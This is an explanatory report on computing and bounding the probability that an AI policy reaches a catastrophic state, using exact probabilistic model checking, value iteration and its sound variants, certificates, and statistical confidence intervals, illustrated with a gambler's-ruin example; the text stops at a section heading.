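# Bounding the probability that an AI policy reaches a catastrophic state: exact model checking, statistical model checking and rare-event simulation

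## The probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state

Many AI systems work in steps. A robot's controller, or a language model running as a software agent, receives a description of its situation and outputs an action. The world then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and the cycle repeats. The failure probability is the chance that a run of the system reaches an unwanted situation, such as a collision or a wiped database. Tools for calculating such probabilities are about two decades old, and engineers used them on network protocols and other randomised systems well before applying them to neural networks. For the worst outcomes, the acceptable probability is perhaps one in a million or less, and it is hard to find a trustworthy upper bound on a probability that small.

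### States, actions and policies

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP). Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, defines an MDP by a finite set of states, including an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available there. Labels such as "goal" or "collision" mark the states of interest. A state is typically a short list of whole numbers, such as a robot's row, column and remaining fuel. The main assumption, called the Markov property, is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects them.

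A policy is the rule that picks the agent's action in each state, which the MDP leaves open. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one samples from a probability distribution over actions. The policy is often a neural network, and it can be a large one. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the policy, and *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) applies the same mathematics to the text a language model generates.

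Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives the rule for building it. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum, over all actions, of the policy's probability of choosing the action in s times the model's probability that the action leads from s to s′. In the paper's example, the policy chooses UP in state A with probability 0.3, and UP leads from A to B with probability 0.2, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

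This is simplest when the policy depends only on the current state. If the policy has memory, the states of the induced chain are whole histories, as *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) explains, and there are far more histories than individual states.

A failure probability therefore depends on both the policy and the environment. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The model has about 22,500 states. The dice and rules stay the same, but the probability that the players pick all the cherries in time is 0.77 under the policy that is best for winning the game and 0.91 under a policy chosen only to pick the cherries.

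### Within a number of steps, or ever

Mark some states as unsafe. The failure probability then comes in two versions, one with a time limit and one without. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the chance of reaching an unsafe state from state s within k steps by a recursion:

- it is 1 if s is unsafe;
- it is 0 if s is safe and k = 0;
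- otherwise it is the average, over the possible next states, of their chances within k − 1 steps, weighted by the transition probabilities.

Their verification problem is to check that this number stays at or below a threshold for every possible start state.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps never falls as k grows and cannot exceed 1, so it converges to a limit. That limit is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and it can be much larger than the k-step probability. If a system runs forever and has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step, its failure probability is about 0.1% within 1,000 steps and 100% over an unlimited run.

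Gross and Spieker trained a network on a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber, in which the player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. When the network always took its most probable action, the probability of ever colliding with an object was 0. When it sampled actions from its output distribution, the probability was 1, presumably because there was no step limit and a single bad move is enough to cause a collision. A reported probability should therefore specify how the policy chooses actions and how many steps the probability covers.

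A program can check a requirement only if someone has written it in a formal language. The common choice is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL property consists of a P with a comparison sign and a threshold, followed by a description of what happens along a run. The diamond ◊ stands for "eventually". Gross gives the example P≤0.01(◊ collision), which requires that a robot collide with probability at most 0.01. "The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is below one in a million" becomes

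P<0.000001(◊ unsafe)

and a time limit goes on the diamond, so that P<0.000001(◊≤1000 unsafe) covers only the first 1,000 steps. The logic also has an "until" operator, U, for requirements that mix safety with getting the job done: P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) demands that the robot reach its goal, with no collision on the way, at least 99% of the time.

Without a threshold, the yes-or-no property becomes a query that returns the probability, which can then be compared with any threshold. PCTL does not strictly allow this, as Gross notes, but the tools do. They can also query an MDP before anyone has chosen a policy. In Storm, an open-source model checker, `Pmax=? [F "unsafe"]` returns the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state under any policy (F, for "finally", means the same as the diamond). If that probability is below the threshold, every policy satisfies the property.

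Textbook-style examples use much laxer thresholds than one in a million. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* illustrates the idea with a limit of 0.1. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from limits with five or more zeros, such as 0.000001.

### The escalation chain

A chain with eight states, called the escalation chain here, is enough to show the problem. Its states are levels 0 to 7, where level 0 is safe and level 7 is a catastrophe. A run starts at level 1. At each step it moves up one level with probability 0.1 or down one level with probability 0.9, and it stops when it reaches level 0 or level 7. The level can be thought of as the number of things that have gone wrong at once in a system that usually recovers. The two probabilities already account for the policy's actions, so this is an induced Markov chain with no choices left in it.

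The problem goes back to the seventeenth century, though its present name, gambler's ruin, came later, and it has an exact solution. Write h(i) for the probability of reaching level 7 from level i. Then h(0) = 0 and h(7) = 1, and for the levels in between

h(i) = 0.1 · h(i+1) + 0.9 · h(i−1).

Split the left-hand side into 0.1 · h(i) + 0.9 · h(i) and rearrange:

h(i+1) − h(i) = 9 · (h(i) − h(i−1)).

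So each gap between neighbouring levels is r = 9 times the gap below it, where r is the ratio of the downward probability to the upward one. The lowest gap, from level 0 to level 1, is h(1) itself. The seven gaps together have to cover the whole distance from 0 to 1, which means

h(1) · (1 + 9 + 9² + … + 9⁶) = 1,

and summing the series gives

h(1) = (r − 1)/(r⁷ − 1) = 8/4,782,968 ≈ 0.00000167.

That is about 1.67 in a million, or exactly one run in 597,871. The same argument gives (9ⁱ − 1)/(9⁷ − 1) for a run that has got as far as level i:

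| Current level | Probability of reaching level 7 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000167 |
| 2 | 0.0000167 |
| 3 | 0.000152 |
| 4 | 0.00137 |
| 5 | 0.0123 |
| 6 | 0.111 |

Even one step from catastrophe, the run gets back to safety eight times in nine.

The time limit matters here too, though less than in the system that runs forever, because the safe end stops most runs early. The quickest way to reach level 7 is six upward steps in a row, so the probability of failure within six steps is 0.1⁶, or exactly one in a million. It rises to 1.45 in a million within eight steps, about 1.60 within ten, and 1.67 with no time limit. The chain therefore meets a requirement of "at most one in a million within seven steps" but would fail if the limit were eight steps.

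### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a tool prints 0.0000017 for this chain. How much the number is worth depends on how the tool arrived at it.

A reported probability may be a rounded version of an exact value, such as the fraction 8/4,782,968. An exact value shows whether the policy meets any required limit on that probability, but computing it takes a lot of computation for large models. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, reports on a 2020 competition between nine verification tools, of which only Storm entered the track for exact fractions.

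The reported probability could be a sound upper bound, which the true probability provably does not exceed. A sound bound can be too far above the true probability to be useful. If the requirement is at most one in a million, a bound of 0.5 in a million proves that the policy meets it. A bound of 10 in a million doesn't settle the question, because the policy may violate the requirement or the bound may just be loose. Some algorithms compute a bound that is both sound and tight by closing in on the true probability from above and below. Bacci and Parker compute a sound bound by abstraction, grouping many states into one so that the smaller model's worst-case failure probability is never below the true one.

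An estimate with a confidence interval comes from random runs, so its guarantee applies to the method rather than to any single interval. Over repeated use, a sound 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. Any single interval may miss the true value, and the output will not show whether it has. The competition required this kind of guarantee from statistical tools, whose answers had to lie within 5% of the true value with probability 0.95.

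Finally, the number could be an estimate with no guarantee, such as an average over simulated runs reported without an interval. Value iteration, long the standard algorithm in probabilistic model checking, can also produce such an estimate. It repeatedly improves a guess and, in its usual form, stops when the guess barely changes. Budde and colleagues explain that the guess can still be some way from the truth at that point. Because value iteration involves no sampling, people easily mistake its result for an exact one. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision setting in Storm from 0.000001 to 0.1, the computed chance of winning the board game Orchard was 0.58 instead of the correct 0.63. That error hardly matters for a board game, but it is about thirty thousand times the entire failure probability of the escalation chain.

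### Small chances and many runs

A risk of 1.67 in a million sounds like something to shrug off, and for a system that runs ten times a year it might be. Widely used AI systems are another matter. The arithmetic is a single multiplication, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) writes out for language models:

expected failures = number of queries × failure probability per query.

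By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If each message triggered one run of the escalation chain, we would expect about 4,200 catastrophes a day. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and one run for each user would lead to about 1,700 expected catastrophes. The chain is a toy model and most chat messages cannot lead to anything catastrophic, but the same multiplication applies whatever the real numbers are.

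For some failures the expected count is the wrong quantity, because one would already be too many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the chance that at least one of n queries produces the bad behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the failure probability of query i. A million independent runs of the escalation chain give an 81% chance of at least one catastrophe. Turned around, the formula shows how strict a requirement has to be. To keep the chance of even a single failure in a billion runs below 1%, the failure probability per run must be no more than about one in a hundred billion.

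Ordinary testing falls far short of that. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A test that ran the escalation chain 1,000 times would show no catastrophe 99.8% of the time, and the tester could easily conclude that the system was safe.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about how to obtain a bound on the failure probability that is low enough to be useful and reliable enough to believe. Advocates of exact model checking want to compute the probability from a mathematical model by exploring its states, which avoids sampling error. Statistical model checking runs the system or a simulator many times at random and gives an estimate with a stated statistical guarantee, without having to enumerate the state space. Rare-event simulation also uses sampling, but because ordinary runs rarely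 fail, it steers the runs towards failure and then corrects the estimate for the steering. Sceptics doubt that a very small probability obtained by any of these methods holds for a real system, because the chance that the model or the test is wrong may be much larger.

Researchers disagree on three questions. The first is whether anyone can explore the state space of a realistic system, or shrink it without making the bound too loose to use. The second is how wrong a rare-event estimate can be, and whether its confidence interval reflects the error. The third is whether a bound that is correct for a model or a test still holds once the system is deployed.

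## Exact model checking: computing the probability from a model

Exact model checking works through the states of a model, without running the system, and adds up the probability of every path to catastrophe, however unlikely. A rare failure is therefore no harder to find than a common one. Testing, by contrast, can only count the catastrophes that happen during the test. If the escalation chain had three more levels, with the catastrophe at level 10, its failure probability would be 2.3 in a billion. A tester would need more than 400 million runs to expect a single failure, while the calculation would only grow from six equations to nine. For a model small enough to explore, the answer has no sampling error and covers runs of any length.

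### From a policy to a set of equations

The calculation starts from a written model of the environment. PRISM, an older model checker than Storm, has an input language that Storm also reads. In that language the escalation chain takes a few lines:

```
dtmc
module chain
  level : [0..7] init 1;
  [] level>0 & level<7 -> 0.1:(level'=level+1) + 0.9:(level'=level-1);
  [] level=0 | level=7 -> true;
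endmodule
label "unsafe" = level=7;
```

The first command gives the two possible moves with their probabilities, and the second keeps a finished run in its final state. The query `P=? [F "unsafe"]` returns the failure probability.

If the model is an MDP rather than a Markov chain, the program also needs the policy. It starts at the initial state, queries the policy for its action there, looks up which states can follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The program leaves states that the policy can never reach out of the model.

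Next the program finds the states from which failure is impossible. It searches backwards from the unsafe states along the transitions, ignoring the probabilities, and assigns 0 to every state it does not reach. In the escalation chain, that is level 0. The program has to set this value because the equations do not determine it. A run at level 0 stays there, so its equation is h(0) = h(0), which every number satisfies, and a wrong value there would make all the others wrong. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) explains that once these zeros are set, a Markov chain's equations have exactly one solution.

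There is one equation for each remaining state. For the chain these are the gambler's-ruin equations for h(1) to h(6), and a program can solve them by substitution, which needs no special pattern in the probabilities. The equation for level 1 gives h(1) = 1/10 · h(2). Putting that into the equation for level 2 gives h(2) = 10/91 · h(3), and so on up to level 6, where h(7) = 1. The answer is the product of six fractions:

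1/10 · 10/91 · 91/820 · 820/7,381 · 7,381/66,430 · 66,430/597,871 = 1/597,871.

### Value iteration and when to stop

Most tools use value iteration instead because, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), it is fast and can handle large models. It applies the recursion step by step, starting with the value 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. Each iteration averages over the values of a state's successors, so after k iterations the state's value is its probability of failure within k steps.

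| Iteration | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000136 | 0.00127 | 0.0122 | 0.1106 |
| 16 | 0.00000167 | 0.0000167 | 0.000152 | 0.00137 | 0.0123 | 0.1111 |

Each iteration gives a nonzero value to one more level below level 7. At iteration 3 the value of level 6 rises from 0.1 to 0.109, because it now includes runs that drop to level 5 and then climb two levels to level 7.

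The usual rule is to stop when no value changes by more than some tolerance, typically 0.000001. Here that happens at iteration 16, when the value for level 1 is only 0.1% too low. The rule works here only because the chain changes level often. If an engineer models the same system in much finer time steps, so that the level stays the same in 999,999 steps out of a million, the probability of ever reaching level 7 is still 1.67 in a million. But the first iteration now raises the value for level 6 from 0 to 0.0000001, which is less than the tolerance, so value iteration stops and returns a failure probability of zero from level 1.

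A relative tolerance, which compares each change with the size of the value, does better but still fails. With the same setting of one in a million, value iteration would run for about 3.4 million iterations and stop at roughly 0.15 in a million, about eleven times too low. Both rules measure how fast the values are changing, which doesn't show how far they are from the true probability. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) states that the tolerance has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error. Since the values start at 0 and increase toward the true probability, stopping early always makes the system look safer than it is.

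PRISM has an option that solves such self-loops directly, which would fix this example, but longer loops can also make a system slow. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tested two tools on a 41-state MDP whose correct answer is 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.19 and MRMC returned 0. They also found the problem in a simplified error handler that had not been designed to cause it, where value iteration gave 0.33 and a sound method gave 0.69.

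Baier and colleagues also checked for such errors on PRISM's own benchmark collection. Of 184 computed probabilities, 34 were wrong by more than one in a million, 13 by more than ten in a million and 4 by more than a hundred in a million. These errors are harmless for most engineering questions but not for a catastrophe bound, since an error of ten in a million is six times the chain's failure probability.

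### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege, in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, fix the stopping rule with interval iteration, which runs two copies of value iteration. One copy starts from 0 and increases, as before. The other starts from 1 for every state where failure is still possible, and decreases. The true value always lies between the two, so their gap is a proven limit on the error.

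For a Markov chain, the upper copy after k iterations is the probability that the run has failed within k steps plus the probability that it is still undecided. Interval iteration therefore counts every unfinished run as a catastrophe. This keeps the upper bound valid but makes it pessimistic, since even at level 6 a run has only about a one-in-nine chance of failing.

Quatmann and Katoen's method, sound value iteration, uses this fact to get a tighter upper bound. Let p be the highest failure probability of any undecided state. From that state, a run fails within k steps with probability a and is still undecided after k steps with probability b. In the second case, its chance of failing later is at most p, so p ≤ a + b·p, and therefore p ≤ a/(1 − b). Because the worst state is unknown, the algorithm takes the largest value of a/(1 − b) over all undecided states. It then multiplies the undecided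 probability by that number instead of by 1. After 16 iterations on the escalation chain, the number is 0.111.

The table shows the resulting bounds for a run that starts at level 1, in millionths:

| Iteration | Lower bound (value iteration) | Upper bound, interval iteration | Upper bound, sound value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.000 | 4,420 | 762 |
| 10 | 1.604 | 313 | 37.5 |
| 16 | 1.671 | 9.00 | 2.49 |
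| 21 | 1.672 | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| 30 | 1.673 | 1.674 | 1.673 |

Ordinary value iteration stopped at iteration 16 with a nearly perfect answer, but at that point interval iteration could prove only that the failure probability was at most 9 in a million. Proving a tighter bound takes more iterations, and can take many more on models that converge slowly. On a small MDP whose true answer is 0.75, Quatmann and Katoen got 0.7248 from ordinary value iteration in both PRISM and Storm. Interval iteration gave the right answer after about 300,000 iterations. On their benchmarks, sound value iteration was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

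Hartmanns and Kaminski use a third method, optimistic value iteration. It runs ordinary value iteration until the usual stopping rule is met, adds a small amount to each value to get a guessed upper bound, and tests the guess with further iterations. If no guessed value rises, the guess is a proven upper bound. In their example, the true probability is 0.5 and the tolerance is a coarse 0.05. Value iteration first stops at 0.42, and the guess is 0.47. The next iteration raises the guess to 0.476, so the algorithm rejects it and resumes value iteration with a smaller tolerance. The second guess, about 0.524, falls to 0.519 when tested, which proves that it is an upper bound.

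Even with a sound method, the user has to choose a suitable tolerance. An absolute error of one in a million is about as large as the chain's answer, so a tool that stayed within it could print anything from 0.67 to 2.67 in a million. One remedy is a relative tolerance, applied this time to the gap between the bounds. For the chain, interval iteration needs 41 iterations to bring that gap below a millionth of the value. If the only question is whether the policy meets a limit, the tool can stop once the upper bound drops below it, which takes 21 iterations for a limit of 2 in a million. A tool should answer "yes" only when the whole interval satisfies the limit. Hartmanns (2021) observes in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that PRISM, Storm and mcsta (a third model checker) apparently did not make this check.

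### Rounding errors and exact fractions

Computer arithmetic adds a further error. Computers normally store numbers in binary with a fixed number of digits, and 0.1, the chain's upward probability, has no exact binary form. Hartmanns gives the example of an American Patriot missile battery that measured time in tenths of a second. After 100 hours of operation, the accumulated rounding error made its estimate of an incoming missile's position wrong by more than half a kilometre, and 28 people died.

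In model checking, rounding can make a small difference vanish. Hartmanns confirmed that PRISM, Storm and mcsta all wrongly reported that a small Markov chain satisfied a simple property, even when he requested a sound algorithm. Modern processors can round every result down or every result up, and his fix uses this to round the lower values in interval iteration down and the upper values up. The resulting bounds hold despite rounding.

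The alternative is to calculate with fractions, as in the substitution above, which avoids rounding. The drawback is that the denominators can become enormous in a large model. In the six equations above, they already grow from two digits to six. Hartmanns concluded that exact methods work only for relatively small models, but more recent results are more favourable. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, compared an exact algorithm with variants of interval iteration and found no overall winner, since each solved many models on which the other failed. It seems worth trying exact arithmetic first when the bound really matters.

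### Certificates and verified programs

All of this assumes that the model checker has no bugs, which has not always been true. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) lists some past bugs, including an omission in the published pseudocode of sound value iteration that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models.

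One way around the problem is to have the model checker output a certificate, a proof of its answer that a much simpler program can check. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) already suggested using exact probabilities for this purpose. In Chatterjee and colleagues' version, a certificate for an upper bound is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per state, with 1 for the unsafe states. The simpler program runs one step of value iteration on the list. If no number goes up, every number is an upper bound on its state's failure probability.

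The escalation chain has a certificate that anyone can check by hand. Give level 7 the number 1, each level below it a ninth of the number above, and level 0 the number 0. If a level between 2 and 6 has the number u, its neighbours have 9u and u/9, and the weighted average is

0.1 · 9u + 0.9 · u/9 = 0.9u + 0.1u = u,

so the number stays the same. At level 1 the lower neighbour has 0, the average is 0.9u, and the number goes down. Nothing goes up, so the certificate is valid. The number for level 1 is 1/9⁶ = 1/531,441, which proves a failure probability of at most 1.88 in a million. That is 12% above the true value, but it is enough for a limit of 2 in a million.

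The check works because value iteration preserves order. If no value in one list exceeds the corresponding value in another, the same holds after an iteration of both. Value iteration starts from a list that nowhere exceeds the certificate, and an iteration never raises any value in the certificate, so the iterated values never exceed it. Their limit, the true probability, doesn't exceed it either. Lower bounds need extra information, but for a catastrophe the upper bound matters more.

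Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and wrote a checker that uses exact fractions. They proved the checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. They solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Plain interval iteration often produced invalid certificates, probably because of rounding, and they fixed this by combining directed rounding with smaller, smoother updates. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually exceeded the 15-minute limit for models with more than 10 million. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to several requirements at once, such as when a robot must reach its goal and avoid collisions.

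Kohlen and colleagues verified the model checker's own code instead. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that interval iteration gives correct bounds, and extended the proof to low-level code with directed rounding, which now runs inside mcsta. The verified code was about as fast as its unverified counterparts on 49 problems with 1 million to 100 million states, although verified programs are often orders of magnitude slower.

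In both projects, the program that reads the text of the model and builds the states is still unverified, so a mistake there would produce a certified answer for the wrong model.

### Joining a neural policy to Storm

Nothing so far depends on how the policy works inside, so the policy can be a neural network. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects Storm to policies trained with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The user supplies the environment as an MDP in PRISM's language. As Storm builds the states, it passes each one to the network, gets an action back, and adds only the states that can follow that action. This produces the induced Markov chain, which Storm then checks like any other.

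The network never becomes part of the equations, so its number of layers and neurons hardly matters, except that a larger network takes longer to answer each query. Methods that analyse the network itself, such as Bacci and Parker's, have to encode its neurons as mathematical constraints, which limits the networks they can handle.

Gross and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the taxi task, a car must carry passengers without running out of fuel, and in the collision task, an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid.

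| Environment | States in the MDP | States under the policy | Building (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 4.8 | about 0 |
| James Bond (Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
| Collision, 10×10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision, 11×11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision, 12×12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 | failed |

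Fixing the policy shrinks the model in the taxi task, where the car visits only 3% of the possible states. On the 10×10 grid, it removes few states but cuts the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could fit the reduced model. Building the model takes most of the time. The James Bond model, for example, took half an hour to build and a fraction of a second to check.

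### Policies that randomise

COOL-MC originally handled stochastic policies by following only the most likely action in each state. This keeps the model small, but the computed probability is for a different, deterministic policy. Suppose the upward moves in the escalation chain came from the policy picking a bad action 10% of the time. The most likely action would always be the good one, so every run in the model would go straight down to level 0, and the computed failure probability would be exactly zero.

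Gross and Spieker therefore keep every action that has a positive probability. They build an MDP containing these actions and the states they lead to, turn it into the induced Markov chain, and give the chain to Storm. They compare the two approaches on three small games: Crazy Climber, an obstacle-avoidance task, and Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road.

| Probability computed | Likeliest action only | Actual policy |
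|---|---|---|
| Freeway: getting across | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
| Avoidance: colliding in under 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |

The shortcut is risky because it made no visible difference in two of the three games, and a user could not have spotted a problem from its output for Crazy Climber.

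The correct method takes a lot of computation because a randomising policy usually gives every action at least a small probability. In all three games, the policy could reach as many states as were reachable under any choice of actions, so fixing the policy no longer removed any. The times also support the claim about network size, since the checks for Crazy Climber and Avoidance took almost equally long, although the Crazy Climber network was listed with 1,024 neurons and the Avoidance network with 64. This was not a controlled comparison, because the two models also differ in their numbers of states and transitions.

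### What the method requires

Someone has to write the model of the environment, with a probability for every transition. COOL-MC lets users train a policy in one environment and check it in another, and assumes no formal relation between the two. The engineer is responsible for making them match, and the computed probability applies to the written model.

The policy must also choose its action from the current state alone, since adding a memory to the state multiplies the number of states.

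Finally, the number of states has to be manageable. The verified code in mcsta handled up to 100 million, but those models had no neural network to query. COOL-MC has to query the network for each state, which takes little compute for a small game-playing network but much more for a language model. The number of states also grows quickly. In the collision grid, the agent and the two obstacles can each be in any of 100 cells, which gives the million states in the table. A third obstacle would make it 100 million, and if positions were real numbers instead of cells, there would be infinitely many.

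## Statistical model checking: estimating the probability from random runs

Statistical model checking (SMC) simulates random runs instead of building the list of states. Each run starts in the initial state. The program queries the policy for an action, draws the next state at random according to the model's probabilities, and repeats until the run fails or ends safely. After k independent runs, the fraction that failed estimates the failure probability, and a statistical method turns it into a confidence interval.

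The program stores only the current state and two counts, so its memory use does not grow with the number of states. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, analysed a model with 17 billion states using 100 and then 1,000 random runs. Adding a third obstacle to the collision task would only give the simulator one more object to move, and positions could be real numbers.

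As with COOL-MC, the policy can be a black box, but the program queries it only in the states that a run visits, which helps if the policy is large and slow. A policy with memory is a problem for exact model checking, but here the simulator keeps the memory during each run. Because the runs are independent, many computers can share the work.

Every run must end. A step limit ensures this, but to estimate the probability of ever failing, the simulator must detect when failure has become impossible. This is easy in the escalation chain because a run that reaches level 0 stays there. A run can also get trapped in a loop of safe states, and detecting such loops may require storing the states already visited. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that memory use is then no longer constant. Most benchmark models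 avoid this problem because their finished runs stay in a single state.

### The Okamoto bound

Each run is like a flip of a biased coin, failing with unknown probability p. Let p̂ be the fraction of k runs that fail. We want to choose k large enough that the probability of p̂ differing from p by ε or more is at most δ.

Write X for the outcome of one run, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and pick any λ > 0. Then p̂ − p is at least ε exactly when e^(λk(p̂−p)) is at least e^(λkε). A quantity that is never negative and has average m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. Because the runs are independent, the average of e^(λk(p̂−p)) is the average of e^(λ(X−p)) multiplied by itself k times, and each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), whatever p is. So

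P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(kλ²/8 − λkε).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2kε²). The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so the total chance of a large error is at most 2e^(−2kε²). Setting this to at most δ gives the Okamoto bound:

k ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 18,445 runs. It doesn't include the number of states or the size of the network, so that many runs are enough for both the eight-state chain and the model with 17 billion states. It also doesn't include p, which is a weakness because the estimate varies much less when failures are rare.

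### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the observed number of failures. Its upper end is the largest p for which that many failures or fewer would occur with probability at least δ/2. Its lower end is the smallest p for which that many or more would occur with probability at least δ/2. The interval misses the true p only if the observed number is improbably low or improbably high, and each happens with probability at most δ/2. Its coverage is therefore at least 1 − δ for every p and every number of runs.

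If 3 of 1,000 runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure probability is 0.06% to 0.87% with the Clopper-Pearson method and 0 to 4.6% with the Okamoto bound. For a precision of ε = 0.01, Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701 runs, about half as many as Okamoto. It needs the most runs when the failure probability is one half. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper-Pearson for estimating probabilities and advise against the Okamoto bound.

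If no run fails, the upper limit has a simple form. With failure probability p, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-sided 95% bound, set this to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a tester sees no failures in 1,000 runs, that supports an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure probability. For the escalation chain, this bound is valid but about 1,800 times the true value. A system that will be run a billion times needs the bound derived earlier, one in a hundred billion. To support that bound, a tester would need 300 billion runs without a failure.

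### What rarity costs

A million runs of the escalation chain produce 1.67 catastrophes on average, and about 19% of the time they produce none. If the tester sees none, the upper bound on the probability is 3 in a million. One catastrophe raises the bound to 4.7 in a million, and two raise it to 6.3. A million runs therefore cannot show that the chain meets a limit of 2 in a million. The tester would need roughly 50 million runs for an even chance of showing it, whereas interval iteration needed 21 iterations.

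Estimating the probability itself takes more runs. The standard deviation of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/k), which for small p is close to √(p/k). Dividing by p gives a relative error of 1/√(pk). Since pk is the expected number of failures, the relative precision depends on the number of failures rather than the number of runs. A 95% interval of ±10% of p requires 1.96/√(pk) = 0.1, or about 384 failures. For the chain, that means about 230 million runs, whereas the Okamoto bound would require 66 trillion.

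How long 230 million runs take depends on how quickly the policy chooses each action. The average run of the chain lasts only 1.25 steps. If each step took a millisecond, as with a small neural network, one processor would finish in a little over three days. If each step took a second, as it might with a language model, it would need about nine years. Each time the event becomes ten times rarer, the tester needs ten times as many runs, unless they use rare-event simulation.

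### Intervals that miss too often

The interval in most textbooks is neither of these two. The normal interval, also called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k)

for 95% confidence. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent outcomes follows a bell curve more and more closely as their number grows. For rare failures the number of runs has to be enormous before this is accurate. If no run fails, p̂ is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which looks like a proof that failure is impossible.

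For the escalation chain, the coverage of a nominal 95% normal interval works out as follows:

| Runs | Chance of seeing no failure | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 85% | 15% |
| 1 million | 19% | 81% |
| 10 million | about 0 | 93% |

In the first two rows, nearly all the misses are intervals from 0 to 0, so the error is in the dangerous direction.

The same fault occurs in tests of language models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found zero-width intervals on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. In simulations with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They disagree with Budde and colleagues about the remedy because they consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary. They prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older method that corrects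 most of the normal interval's faults.

They judge an interval by its average coverage over success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, almost none of which are near one in a million. Budde and colleagues require the full coverage for every possible p. The Wilson interval fails that stricter test on the escalation chain. With 100,000 runs its coverage is about 85%, because a single failure puts the whole interval above the true probability, though this error overstates the risk. After n runs without a failure, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is about 3.8/n, against 3.7/n for the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. For an upper bound on a rare failure, the choice between these two matters much less than avoiding the normal interval.

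### Stopping when the result looks good

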